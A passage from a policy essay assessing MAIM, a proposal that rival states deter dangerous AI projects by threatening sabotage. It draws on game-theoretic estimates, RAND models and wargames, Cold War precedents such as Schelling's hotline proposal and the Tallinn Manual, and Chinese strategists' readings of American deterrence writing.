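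The AI-assisted speed-up that Amodei described in September 2026 has made this problem more pressing than it was in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research. AI assistance alone does not cross the line, but as AI does more of the work, whether a project has crossed it depends increasingly on whether people still choose the experiments and understand the results. Satellite images cannot show this, and the chips and electricity may be the same either way. A company could also keep a few researchers to approve decisions they no longer understand, and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

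A rival that needs three months to notice, confirm and disrupt a recursion has enough time if the recursion takes a year. If earlier automation has shortened the recursion to two months, the rival will be too late, however firmly both governments believe in MAIM. Belief could still help if it made the leader stay well short of full automation, but competitors would then have to trust that the leader was doing so.

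Abecassis would prefer a line that is easier to monitor, such as a limit on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres. Such a line would give governments more time to respond, but they would have to give up some benefits of AI long before the danger was obvious.

### Is sabotage worse than stopping?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised an objection that would apply even if every government believed in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that halting AI development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". A country would lose its programme either way, so it might as well keep developing AI.

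In the sabotage game, the leader got 0 if it held back and lost 10 if it raced and the rival sabotaged it. That loss is too large if sabotage only stops the project. Suppose the leader instead loses only an investment worth 1. If *q* is the chance of sabotage, racing is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 10 − 11*q*. The leader holds back only if *q* is above about 91%, compared with 50% in the original game.

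Sabotage might not stop an AI project. Abecassis points out that if someone corrupts a training run, engineers can return to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to different organizations, so disabling most of them at once would be hard. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

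Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and would have a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it kept fortifying its projects and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. They also doubt that any country would persist under these conditions. Their reply makes a good case that the threat would slow a race, but a less convincing one that it would deter countries from racing, because the leader may still be better off in a slower race than giving up.

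Rivals could threaten targets other than the AI project itself, so that being sabotaged would be worse for a state than stopping. Abecassis argues that this would replace deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, with deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate. *Against racing to AGI* describes a similar danger if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range conventional missile strike that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. American officials who fully understood MAIM could still have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack was coming.

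### Delaney's 25%

Delaney's estimate combines several of these objections. His first figure is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. His main reason for doubt is that nuclear weapons might still protect China. The second figure is a 60% chance of effective sabotage, since China might fear retaliation or expect to catch up by stealing American models. The third is a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Delaney thinks most Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, but also that backing down could look weak.

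Only the first row of the table uses Delaney's own figures. The other rows show what could happen if publication or the link between the premises changed those figures.

| Assumption | China is alarmed | Its attacks cause a long delay | The US backs down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Publication alarms China | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32% |
| China is certain of the danger | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36% |
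| Publication also makes the US keener to win | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 24% |
| China attacks mainly when it expects the US to yield | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 34% |

Even complete certainty in Beijing raises the result only to 36% if nothing else changes. Greater alarm might also make China more willing to attack, and raising the second figure to 0.8 would bring the result to 48%. But the same text could persuade Americans that superintelligence is worth a confrontation. With the first figure at 0.9 and the second at 0.6, publication makes the prediction less likely to come true if the chance of American retreat falls below 47%.

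Delaney treats the three premises as largely independent, though he acknowledges that China will be less likely to attack if it expects strong American retaliation. Multiplying the figures is valid even if the premises are not independent, as long as each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true. The result would be too low if 60% were instead the chance of American retreat estimated without knowing whether China would attack.

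To see why, suppose the United States would yield in 60% of cases and China has some idea which cases these are. China carries out effective sabotage 80% of the time when the United States would yield, and 30% of the time when it would not. The overall chance of effective sabotage is still 60% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). But the United States yields in 80% of the cases where sabotage happens (0.48 ÷ 0.60), which gives the last row of the table.

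The calculation also leaves out cases where the threat alone keeps the United States from racing. There would be no attacks in those cases, so the second premise would be false and they would add nothing to the 25%. Delaney intends his conclusion to cover them, and he notes that if the United States expected to be sabotaged and then back down, it might do best not to race openly at all. The figure is therefore a better guide to whether a campaign of sabotage would work than to whether belief in MAIM would make one unnecessary.

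### Formal models and wargames

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, one of several mathematical models of the race, starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other. The rivalry gets worse when the model allows for AI-designed "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated play. The result for repeated play contrasts with Myerson's argument that repetition can sustain restraint. The model supports the claim that states would sabotage each other's AI, but it treats sabotage as part of the competition, not as a threat that prevents it.

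In a separate RAND model, each government decides whether to speed up its country's work on AGI by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. The outcome can again be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but according to RAND's newsletter, both governments might also conclude that the risks outweigh the advantage. Because the outcome depends on perceptions, a persuasive text could in principle change it in either direction.

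*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If it fails, it suffers destruction *D*, and it pays a cost *I* whether it succeeds or not. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds a threshold *V*\*:

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

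With π at 0.5, *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. Doubling *D* raises this threshold to 2,020. If better-protected enemy weapons instead cut π to 0.1 while *D* stays at 1,000, the threshold rises to 9,100. Fear of war and survivable weapons both make a first strike less attractive.

In the model's AGI race, *D* has no effect on the decision to deploy a dangerous AI. A state that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe. Persuading both governments that superintelligence could be disastrous would therefore not stop either of them. But the model's central assumption, that waiting doesn't make a state safer, would fail if the state could reliably sabotage its rival while it waited. The result therefore doesn't rule out MAIM, but it makes the reliability of sabotage, which Abecassis and Mazarr doubt, more important.

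*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the leader could remove its rival's reason to attack. The rival does not know whether the leader would use a decisive advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does not, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The signals include promises that would hurt the leader if it later broke them ("tying hands") and sacrifices it makes immediately ("sunk costs").

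Delaney doubts that a promise could bind the United States once nobody was strong enough to punish it. He suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without that safeguard. China would still have to verify that the Americans had done so.

Wargames give some idea of how people might behave, although the players face no real danger. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments and AI companies. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). This supports the claim that a losing state might attack, but it also means the prospect of attack had not deterred the leader.

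Abecassis describes a milder pattern from two tabletop exercises, one based on *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development in any game, though he admits his sample is small.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants recommended how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. MAIM depends on governments accepting a similar belief and then responding in careful stages. People who were already inclined to act aggressively may have been readier to believe in the advantage, so the exercises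 do not show that the belief caused the aggression. A better test would be to present the case for MAIM to some groups of players and not to others.

### Should AI projects be harder to attack?

Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM uses first strikes as the means of enforcement. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and fortify its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

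This approach also depends on belief. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no country would suddenly face defeat, but he concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. If leaders expected a sudden leap, a promise not to attack would do little to calm them.

Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intent, while Mazarr treats it as a source of stability. If American officials followed Mazarr's advice and built a data centre underground to prevent a war, Chinese officials who had accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's view could see it as a reason to attack.

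## Can authors outside government create a focal point between states?

A fortified data centre would alarm neither government if officials in Washington and Beijing both accepted Mazarr's view that it makes war less likely. They could also avoid misunderstanding if both accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's view and left their data centres exposed. None of these authors can make either government agree, but Schelling thought that someone without authority could sometimes settle such a question just by suggesting an answer.

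### Directing traffic

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a traffic jam in which a bystander starts directing cars at the crossing. The drivers obey, although they have no duty to, because everyone gets through faster if they all follow the same directions. If nobody took charge, each driver might lose ten minutes. If the bystander's directions delayed the north–south drivers by one minute and the east–west drivers by four, the east–west drivers would prefer the shorter delay, but they would still rather lose four minutes than ten. Drivers would have reason to ignore the bystander if he kept them waiting longer than the jam would have, or if a second bystander began giving different signals.

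When no outcome stands out, a mediator can also create a focal point with a dramatic suggestion, because each side knows that the other has heard it. Schelling thought the white line down the middle of a road was a mediator too. The line could be well off centre before drivers on the narrower side gained anything by ignoring it. A suggestion therefore doesn't have to be perfectly fair, although the experiments with unequal payoffs give reason to doubt that it can be very unfair.

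Outside authors can propose rules more easily than they can make threats, because they cannot commit a government to carrying out a threat. Schelling remarked that a man can show he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it by saying so, and an essayist can only make statements. An author who proposes a rule doesn't have to prove resolve. Readers in each government only have to see that the rule would suit them if the other side followed it too.

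The two governments must also be willing to deal with each other. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, points out that negotiations over foreign aid prompted Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining more than the struggle with the Soviet Union did. Those negotiations were between the United States and its allies. An enemy may not expect to settle differences by negotiation, as allies do, and then even a sensible suggestion may not lead to agreement.

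### The hotline and the Berlin memo

In 1958 Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, were the first to suggest to American officials a direct line between the leaders of the two superpowers. According to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), Gorkin raised the idea in 1960 with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, who was running for president, and both were interested. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted Kennedy to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit in June 1961, but nobody brought it up there. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962 and the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty in June, but the talks then stalled.

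The Cuban missile crisis that October showed both governments how badly they needed a faster channel, and they signed an agreement to create one in June 1963. They chose a teletype, which sends written messages, because they feared a telephone call could lead to mistranslations, outbursts and hasty decisions. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines* describes the agreement as the first exception to a stalemate in arms control.

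The hotline was easy to accept because neither government had to give up weapons or trust the other. A leader who doubted a message could ignore it and be no worse off. Both governments were also looking for something like it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and Kennedy presented a programme of measures to reduce the risk of war to the United Nations in September 1961. They might well have thought of a hotline after the Cuban crisis even if Schelling and Gorkin had never mentioned one. 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* reports that Schelling himself credited *Red Alert*, the thriller on which *Dr. Strangelove* was based, with making the superpowers more aware of the need for direct communication.

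The two governments first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages. Soviet leaders used it for more purposes than its founders had intended, according to Simon and Simon, who consider it a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. But Johnson and Kosygin both valued it, Moscow and Washington have modernized it several times, and other states have set up their own hotlines.

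Schelling also advised Kennedy on threats. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, he wrote a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out there. As Gavin (2026) recounts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling wanted the United States to choose targets for the message their destruction would send, not for their military value, and to be ready to make a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Kennedy read the memo, and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, noted that it had made a "deep impression". Paul Nitze, then at the Pentagon, objected that if the United States used three weapons, Moscow might reply with six and Washington with twelve, until somebody launched a full first strike.

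That October, Kennedy approved a secret plan for a conflict over Berlin. If conventional fighting failed, the first nuclear step would be a selective attack to demonstrate the will to use nuclear weapons. Schelling may have influenced this step, though others in Washington were thinking along similar lines. But he had not created a focal point between the two governments, because Soviet leaders had read neither the memo nor the plan. If Kennedy had ordered the attack, they would have had to guess what it meant while deciding how to respond.

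### Former officials propose a rule

In the spring of 1982, *Foreign Affairs* published a proposal by four former senior American officials. McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara had served Kennedy and Johnson, George Kennan had conceived the policy of containing the Soviet Union, and Gerard Smith had negotiated the first agreements limiting the superpowers' long-range weapons. NATO then planned to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by other means. The four doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. They wanted the alliance to strengthen its conventional forces and consider promising never to use nuclear weapons first.

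Alexander Haig, President Reagan's Secretary of State, publicly rejected the idea of promising not to use nuclear weapons first almost at once. In the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*, four prominent West Germans argued that such a promise would make a conventional war in Europe more likely. The Soviet Union made the promise in June 1982, but it had called for a mutual pledge years earlier, so the article may not have influenced that decision. Western governments had little reason to rely on the Soviet promise. After the Cold War, East German records showed that the Warsaw Pact had rehearsed using nuclear weapons early in a war, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. The United States has still not made one.

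The proposal had experienced authors, a wide readership and a clear rule. But the rule favoured whichever side had the stronger conventional forces. NATO's governments thought the Soviet Union did, so they preferred no agreement to this one.

In 1983, McNamara wrote that he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first and believed they had agreed. If so, both presidents accepted the rule in private while publicly declaring the opposite. A public promise would have removed the doubt Washington was trying to create in Moscow, so governments may find a rule like this harder to announce than to follow.

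On 4 January 2007, *The Wall Street Journal* printed an article calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Two of its authors, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, had been secretaries of state under Republican presidents. The others were William Perry, President Clinton's former Secretary of Defense, and Sam Nunn, a former Democratic chairman of the Senate's armed services committee. The steps they proposed included smaller arsenals, more warning time before a launch, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests and an end to the production of material for bombs.

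Barack Obama adopted the goal of a world without nuclear weapons while running for president, and in April 2009 he announced in Prague that the United States would seek it. A few weeks later he received the four men at the White House and said they had helped inspire his policy. That statement is unusually direct evidence of their influence. In September, Obama chaired a meeting of the United Nations Security Council that unanimously resolved to create the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons.

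Governments found the specific steps much harder. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to a limit of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, but they would probably have negotiated a new treaty anyway because an earlier one had just expired. The new treaty expired in February 2026. The US Senate never ratified the test ban, and every state that had nuclear weapons in 2007 still has them.

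Zero is about as prominent a number as anyone could propose, but the goal would not sustain itself. If every other country had disarmed, a government that secretly kept ten warheads would have an enormous advantage, and each government knows that the others can see this too. The article acknowledged this problem and called for verification, but no existing inspection system could provide enough of it. Governments could easily endorse the goal because doing so did not oblige them to disarm by any date.

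### The *Tallinn Manual*

In 2009 NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, invited about twenty lawyers, led by the American law professor Michael Schmitt, to work out how the existing law of war applies to cyber operations. They published 95 rules in 2013 as the *Tallinn Manual*, and a second edition in 2017 had 154, many of them about peacetime. The lawyers wrote as individuals, so their rules bound neither NATO nor any government. They also claimed to be restating existing law, not proposing new law. As with other strategy texts, describing a rule as existing law can help to make it so, because a rule of international law becomes firmer as more governments accept it as law.

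The manual soon became a standard reference for government lawyers, and more than 50 states took part in consultations on the second edition. Since then, dozens of governments have published their own positions on the law, often using the manual's terms but not always reaching its conclusions. For example, according to the manual, a cyber operation can break international law by violating another state's sovereignty. Britain's attorney general denied in 2018 that there was any such specific rule, but the French and Dutch governments took a position similar to the manual's in 2019.

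It is less clear that the manual has changed what states do to each other. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), by the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, examined eleven cyber operations from 2013 to 2017 and found little sign that governments treated the manual's rules as binding. Victim states often preferred not to say which law an attacker had broken, perhaps because they wanted to be free to do the same. The manual gave governments a shared vocabulary and a shared set of questions, but it did not settle some of the important ones.

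The *Tallinn Manual* matters for MAIM, which relies on cyberattacks. Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would count as one. Schmitt's group agreed that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, met this test. MAIM would require American officials to see similar damage to a data centre as a limited and expected response. An official whose lawyer used the manual would first ask whether the country had suffered an illegal use of force. These views are compatible, since a use of force can be limited and is sometimes legal. But a government would find it harder to present its sabotage as routine because its rival's lawyers already know the manual.

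### Did the civilian strategists matter?

Scholars also disagree about whether the strategists' general theories, as opposed to particular proposals like the hotline, changed what governments did. In *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, Echevarria (2018) reports that Schelling later denied that his theories had directly influenced American Cold War policy. In his 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling complained that journals for policymakers used little of the theory beyond some jargon. One editor had made him remove his small payoff tables from an arms control article to avoid intimidating readers.

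But a story in the same preface points the other way. John Strachey, who had been a British defence minister after the war, told Schelling how much the book had done for his thinking. Schelling tried to guess which of his sophisticated ideas had impressed Strachey, but it was the most basic one, that enemies can have common interests that are inseparable from their conflict. Strachey had never understood this before. That kind of influence would be hard to find in any government file, and even the author might not notice it.

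In *Blind Oracles* (2006), a study of American intellectuals and foreign policy from Kennan to Kissinger, the historian Bruce Kuklick argued that politicians mostly made decisions for political reasons and then used the experts' ideas to justify them. The history of the hotline partly supports him, because the proposal made slow progress for four years until a crisis gave both leaders a reason to hurry. But the crisis doesn't explain why this particular proposal was ready for them to use.

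Gavin thinks Schelling had more influence than Schelling claimed, and is worried by much of it. In his work on stability, Schelling argued that each side is safer if neither can disarm the other by striking first, and Gavin argues that this work helped to shape arms control. In his work on coercion, Schelling argued that a government can gain by exploiting the risk of war, which Gavin says helped to inspire the bombing of North Vietnam. Gavin thinks the two ideas were at odds, though Schelling developed them at almost the same time.

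Schelling's ideas spread largely through people he knew. He wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* with Morton Halperin, and members of the new Kennedy administration received copies within weeks of taking office. Many of them came from the same universities or from RAND. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, Gavin recalled Kissinger telling him that the most interesting workshop or conference of his life was the arms control group Schelling had set up at Harvard and MIT. Schelling later wrote the foreword to a 2013 book on strategic stability co-edited by Elbridge Colby, who now runs policy at the Pentagon.

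Adler (1992) goes further in *The emergence of cooperation*, arguing that American experts' theory of arms control spread to the Soviet Union and gave rise to the ABM Treaty. But Gavin points out that Nixon, who signed the treaty, wanted nuclear superiority and did not accept the core of the stability argument. Two governments can evidently agree on a rule without either leader believing the theory behind it, which makes an outside author's task easier.

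The bombing of North Vietnam is a more troubling example. John McNaughton, a friend and protégé of Schelling's, helped plan it at the Pentagon. The planners hoped that gradually increasing the pain would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Echevarria says the extent of Schelling's involvement is still unclear, and that his biographer, Robert Dodge, strongly disputes the account by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Even if Schelling's theory did change American policy, the bombing did not make the adversary behave as the theory predicted. Schelling later explained that the Viet Cong had not been rational, but they may simply have been willing to endure more pain than the theory allowed for.

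Bundy's note and the plan that Kennedy approved in October suggest that Kennedy took Schelling's Berlin memo more seriously than Gavin imagined in the interview, when he said Kennedy must have thought it was "really nuts". Gavin also said Soviet records show that Moscow didn't understand the signal when Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert during the Middle East war of 1973. An essayist who describes what a future attack would mean can hardly expect to be understood better than a president who moves real weapons.

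In *The Magicians of Nuclear Strategy*, Fraise (2026) accepts that the strategists' direct effect on war plans is still in dispute. He argues that their main achievement was to turn deterrence into a "script" of what officials should do and what would follow. The script gave officials a sense of control over events that nobody could predict. They could not check whether it worked, because nobody can observe a war that deterrence has prevented. Fraise compares the strategists to magicians, who also perform rituals to make dangerous activities feel more certain. He argues that the strategists' work made nuclear deterrence seem sensible and therefore possible.

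Fraise and Kuklick both doubt that the theories were valuable as science. But if Kuklick is right, officials would have done much the same without them, whereas Fraise thinks officials needed them as a script to act at all. Fraise's argument is plausible for the 1950s, when nobody had experience of two nuclear powers confronting each other. It is also hard to test, because almost any confident official could be following a script. A script that reassures officials in Washington also does not coordinate them with Soviet officials unless the Soviets know the same script and expect the Americans to follow it.

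### What the MAIM authors can offer

The hotline was cheap, served both governments equally and left each able to protect itself if the other behaved badly. No first use and nuclear disarmament each lacked at least one of these advantages, although their authors were more famous than Schelling was in 1958 and had far more government experience. Access helped get a proposal read but could not make it attractive to the other side.

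Schmidt has more access than most private authors. He chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and then the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. In its 2021 final report, the commission recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping humans in control of such decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

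The commission was an official body, and many other people had suggested the same rule, so Schmidt cannot take all the credit. Still, the example is encouraging for anyone proposing rules about AI. The rule is simple, and neither government wanted to hand its nuclear weapons to a machine anyway. That also means the rule may have changed very little. Neither government can easily check whether the other is following it.

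MAIM requires much more of the leading country, and Schmidt cannot threaten sabotage on China's behalf or promise that the United States will yield to it.

Wang's company, Scale AI, worked for the Pentagon, so he knew the officials who would have to plan for sabotage. But in January 2025, six weeks before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, he placed a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. That June he joined Meta to lead its effort to build superintelligence. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether Wang still expected sabotage to stop such projects.

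Hendrycks has never held a comparable public office. His influence comes from running the Center for AI Safety, advising AI companies and persuading well-known people to support a common position. In 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Such influence helps make a proposal prominent, but signing a statement about a danger commits people to much less than accepting a particular way to reduce it.

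Chinese officials may see the three authors as part of the American side. All three are American and support restrictions on China's supply of chips, and two have worked closely with the Pentagon. As with Schelling's off-centre white line, Chinese officials could still accept a rule proposed by Americans if it left China better off than having no rule. But they would have good reason to examine it carefully, and both governments would find it easier to discuss a similar proposal written jointly by Chinese and American authors.

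As of December 2026, no government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM, and no legislature appears to have made it law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommended the strategy for the Trump administration's AI plan, but neither the plan published in July 2025 nor Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission that November adopted deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks discussed the idea in the Eisenhower building, but that falls far short of a president announcing it. Governments might be planning such sabotage in secret, since they seldom publish plans for covert operations. But a secret American plan would not show that China had accepted the same rules, just as Kennedy's plan for Berlin did not show that Khrushchev had accepted them.

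Some parts of MAIM could succeed without the rest. The two governments could set up a channel for asking about a suspicious AI project or a cyberattack without accepting a right to sabotage each other. They could also agree to tell each other which attacks they would regard as the start of a war. These proposals resemble the hotline, and an AI incident that frightened both governments might create the same sudden demand for them. Keeping data centres away from cities is also part of MAIM, but a remote data centre would not show that anyone had accepted Hendrycks's argument, because companies already look for cheap land and plentiful electricity, often far from large cities.

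## How do Chinese strategists read American writing on AI races and deterrence?

An American proposal can help Washington and Beijing settle on a rule only if Chinese officials read it and understand it as its author intended. As of December 2026, no Chinese official, military author or leading strategist appears to have published a reply to MAIM, to *Situational Awareness* or to the Commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project. But Chinese authors have written a good deal about related subjects, such as American nuclear theory, American technology policy and the danger of losing control of AI. Their work gives some idea of how they would read these proposals.

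### What reached Chinese readers

*AI 2027* has the clearest evidence of being read in China. Within a day of its release in April 2025, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan published a Chinese summary, which the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper also carried. The summary included a timeline in which AI would automate programming in 2026 and a system called Agent-4 would surpass human researchers in September 2027. But the summary omitted everything about China, including the race with the United States that drives the plot. Many other Chinese summaries made similar cuts. It is unclear whether the writers were censoring themselves or following instructions. Readers in China could still open the original English site.

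A thread about *AI 2027* on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views. Several contributors complained that the story made China the villain. Others called it half science fiction and suspected its purpose was to influence American policy. They were partly right about the purpose, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors hoped to start a debate.

These readers were bloggers and forum users, so their reactions are weak evidence of what officials thought. But the cuts show how hard it can be to create common knowledge by publishing. An American official who knew that *AI 2027* had circulated in China could still be wrong about what people there had learned from it.

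Some Chinese technologists read American writing directly. *Topology of "China AI"* profiles an engineer who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He starts the day by scrolling through X and debates on LessWrong, an American forum where many people worry about superintelligence.

Scholars have more regular contact. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019. Each has published three studies of AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in a Tsinghua report on AI in the two countries. A chapter by Lu Chuanying in the same report compares the Chinese and American paths to AGI. Unlike most readers of an essay, participants in such meetings can ask what an author meant, but they do not decide policy.

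Some Americans worried that Chinese leaders would take the essays too seriously. Hanania's *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* discussed Aschenbrenner's claim that the United States was in a race with China. Its title raised the possibility that Aschenbrenner's essay would itself provoke Beijing, though no known Chinese document shows that it did.

### The meaning of *weishe*

Chinese authors usually translate "deterrence" as *weishe* (威慑). Western theorists distinguish deterrence from what Schelling called "compellence", making an adversary do something. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate researcher at Fudan University, says that China's military research institutes use *weishe* for both. Keeping an army from crossing a border and forcing it to withdraw would both count as *weishe*.

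The Chinese word for deterrence also sounds more hostile than the English one. In the South China Morning Post's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024), Jiang said some Chinese scholars associate American talk of deterrence with humiliation and bullying. Americans also speak of deterrence in cyberspace and outer space, so some Chinese people conclude that the United States wants to coerce China in every field. Jiang feared this could lead Beijing to prepare for the worst.

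A Chinese reader who saw MAIM described as a proposal for mutual *weishe* might therefore expect it to include threats meant to force China to change course. That reader would be partly right even by the Western definition, and a better translation would not change that. Threatening sabotage to make a government accept inspections, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, or abandon a project it has already started, is compellence in Schelling's sense.

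A government may also find it harder to give in to a public demand. Suppose China is the leader in the sabotage game, where racing is worth 10 − 20*q* if the chance of sabotage is *q*. If holding back after a public American threat would look like submission and so be worth 3 less, China would hold back only if *q* were above 65%, instead of 50%. A private warning might avoid this loss, but it would do less to show other countries what the rule was.

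### American nuclear theory in China

China's experience of nuclear threats helps explain why the word "deterrence" sounds hostile. In 1953 President Eisenhower threatened to use nuclear weapons if China refused to negotiate an end to the Korean War. Jiang compared the feeling to that of unarmed villagers facing a tyrant who waves a big stick at the village entrance. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping both recognized the deterrent power of nuclear weapons, but it was long taboo in China to call the country's own nuclear policy deterrence.

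American deterrence theory reached China in the 1980s. According to Jiang, Chinese strategists came to take MAD for granted, although it came out of an arms race between two other countries. He thinks it no longer fits, because technology has changed the conditions for deterrence. Military authors had doubts too. Wang Hongzhang, a researcher at the college that trains commanders of China's missile forces, wrote in 2012 that Western theories could not solve the problems of Chinese nuclear strategy. The field is still small in China. In 2021 Yang Yuan, of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, complained that strategists were neglecting a question of national survival.

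The analogy with mutual assured destruction may reassure Chinese readers less than American ones. A Chinese strategist could ask why Washington would accept that its data centres are vulnerable when it has traditionally refused to acknowledge that its cities are.

Chinese specialists have adopted some American theory. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes scholars who use the idea of strategic stability to study missile defence and cyberattacks, and some who have extended it to outer space. A Tsinghua scholar, replying on the CISS website to an American author on military AI, relied on the "security dilemma", a term the American political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950 for how states that try to protect themselves make each other less safe. Such theories may be easier to borrow because they explain how both sides can get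 into danger without treating either as the aggressor.

Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, has written about moving beyond the "Thucydides trap", a better-known American idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Cai argues that AI intensifies the struggle for power but also ties China and the United States together through supply chains, shared risks and a common community of researchers. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition". As Merton pointed out, people who believe that war is likely may help to cause it, so a Chinese scholar who disputes the forecast may also be trying to prevent it from coming true.

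The taboo on talking about deterrence has weakened. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would build "a strong system of strategic deterrence". Jiang wants China to develop doctrines that foreigners can understand, so that other countries don't have to guess what it would do as its arsenal grows. American officials had tried something similar with Moscow.

Chinese experts have also applied these ideas to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they expect AI to undermine strategic stability, most often because it could lead to miscalculation or escalation. According to the American site Lawfare, scholars affiliated with the Chinese air force think AI will make crises harder to control. Lawfare also cites Chinese experts who fear that a race could lead countries to deploy military AI before testing it properly. These experts were writing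 about weapons and command systems, not about sabotage to prevent superintelligence. But people with these worries would have good reason to doubt MAIM, which could require a government to decide quickly, on poor information, whether to attack.

### Warning, containment or threat?

Chinese readers could take American writing about dangerous AI as a sincere warning, as cover for holding China back, or as a threat. All three readings have some support in Chinese publications, and the same author may combine them.

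Party leaders and state media have accepted much of the warning about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that governments must ensure AI "always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A 2026 commentary by the state news agency Xinhua added that the horse might run wild without reins. Xinhua recommended control as a way to keep moving fast, whereas some of the American warnings were arguments for slowing down.

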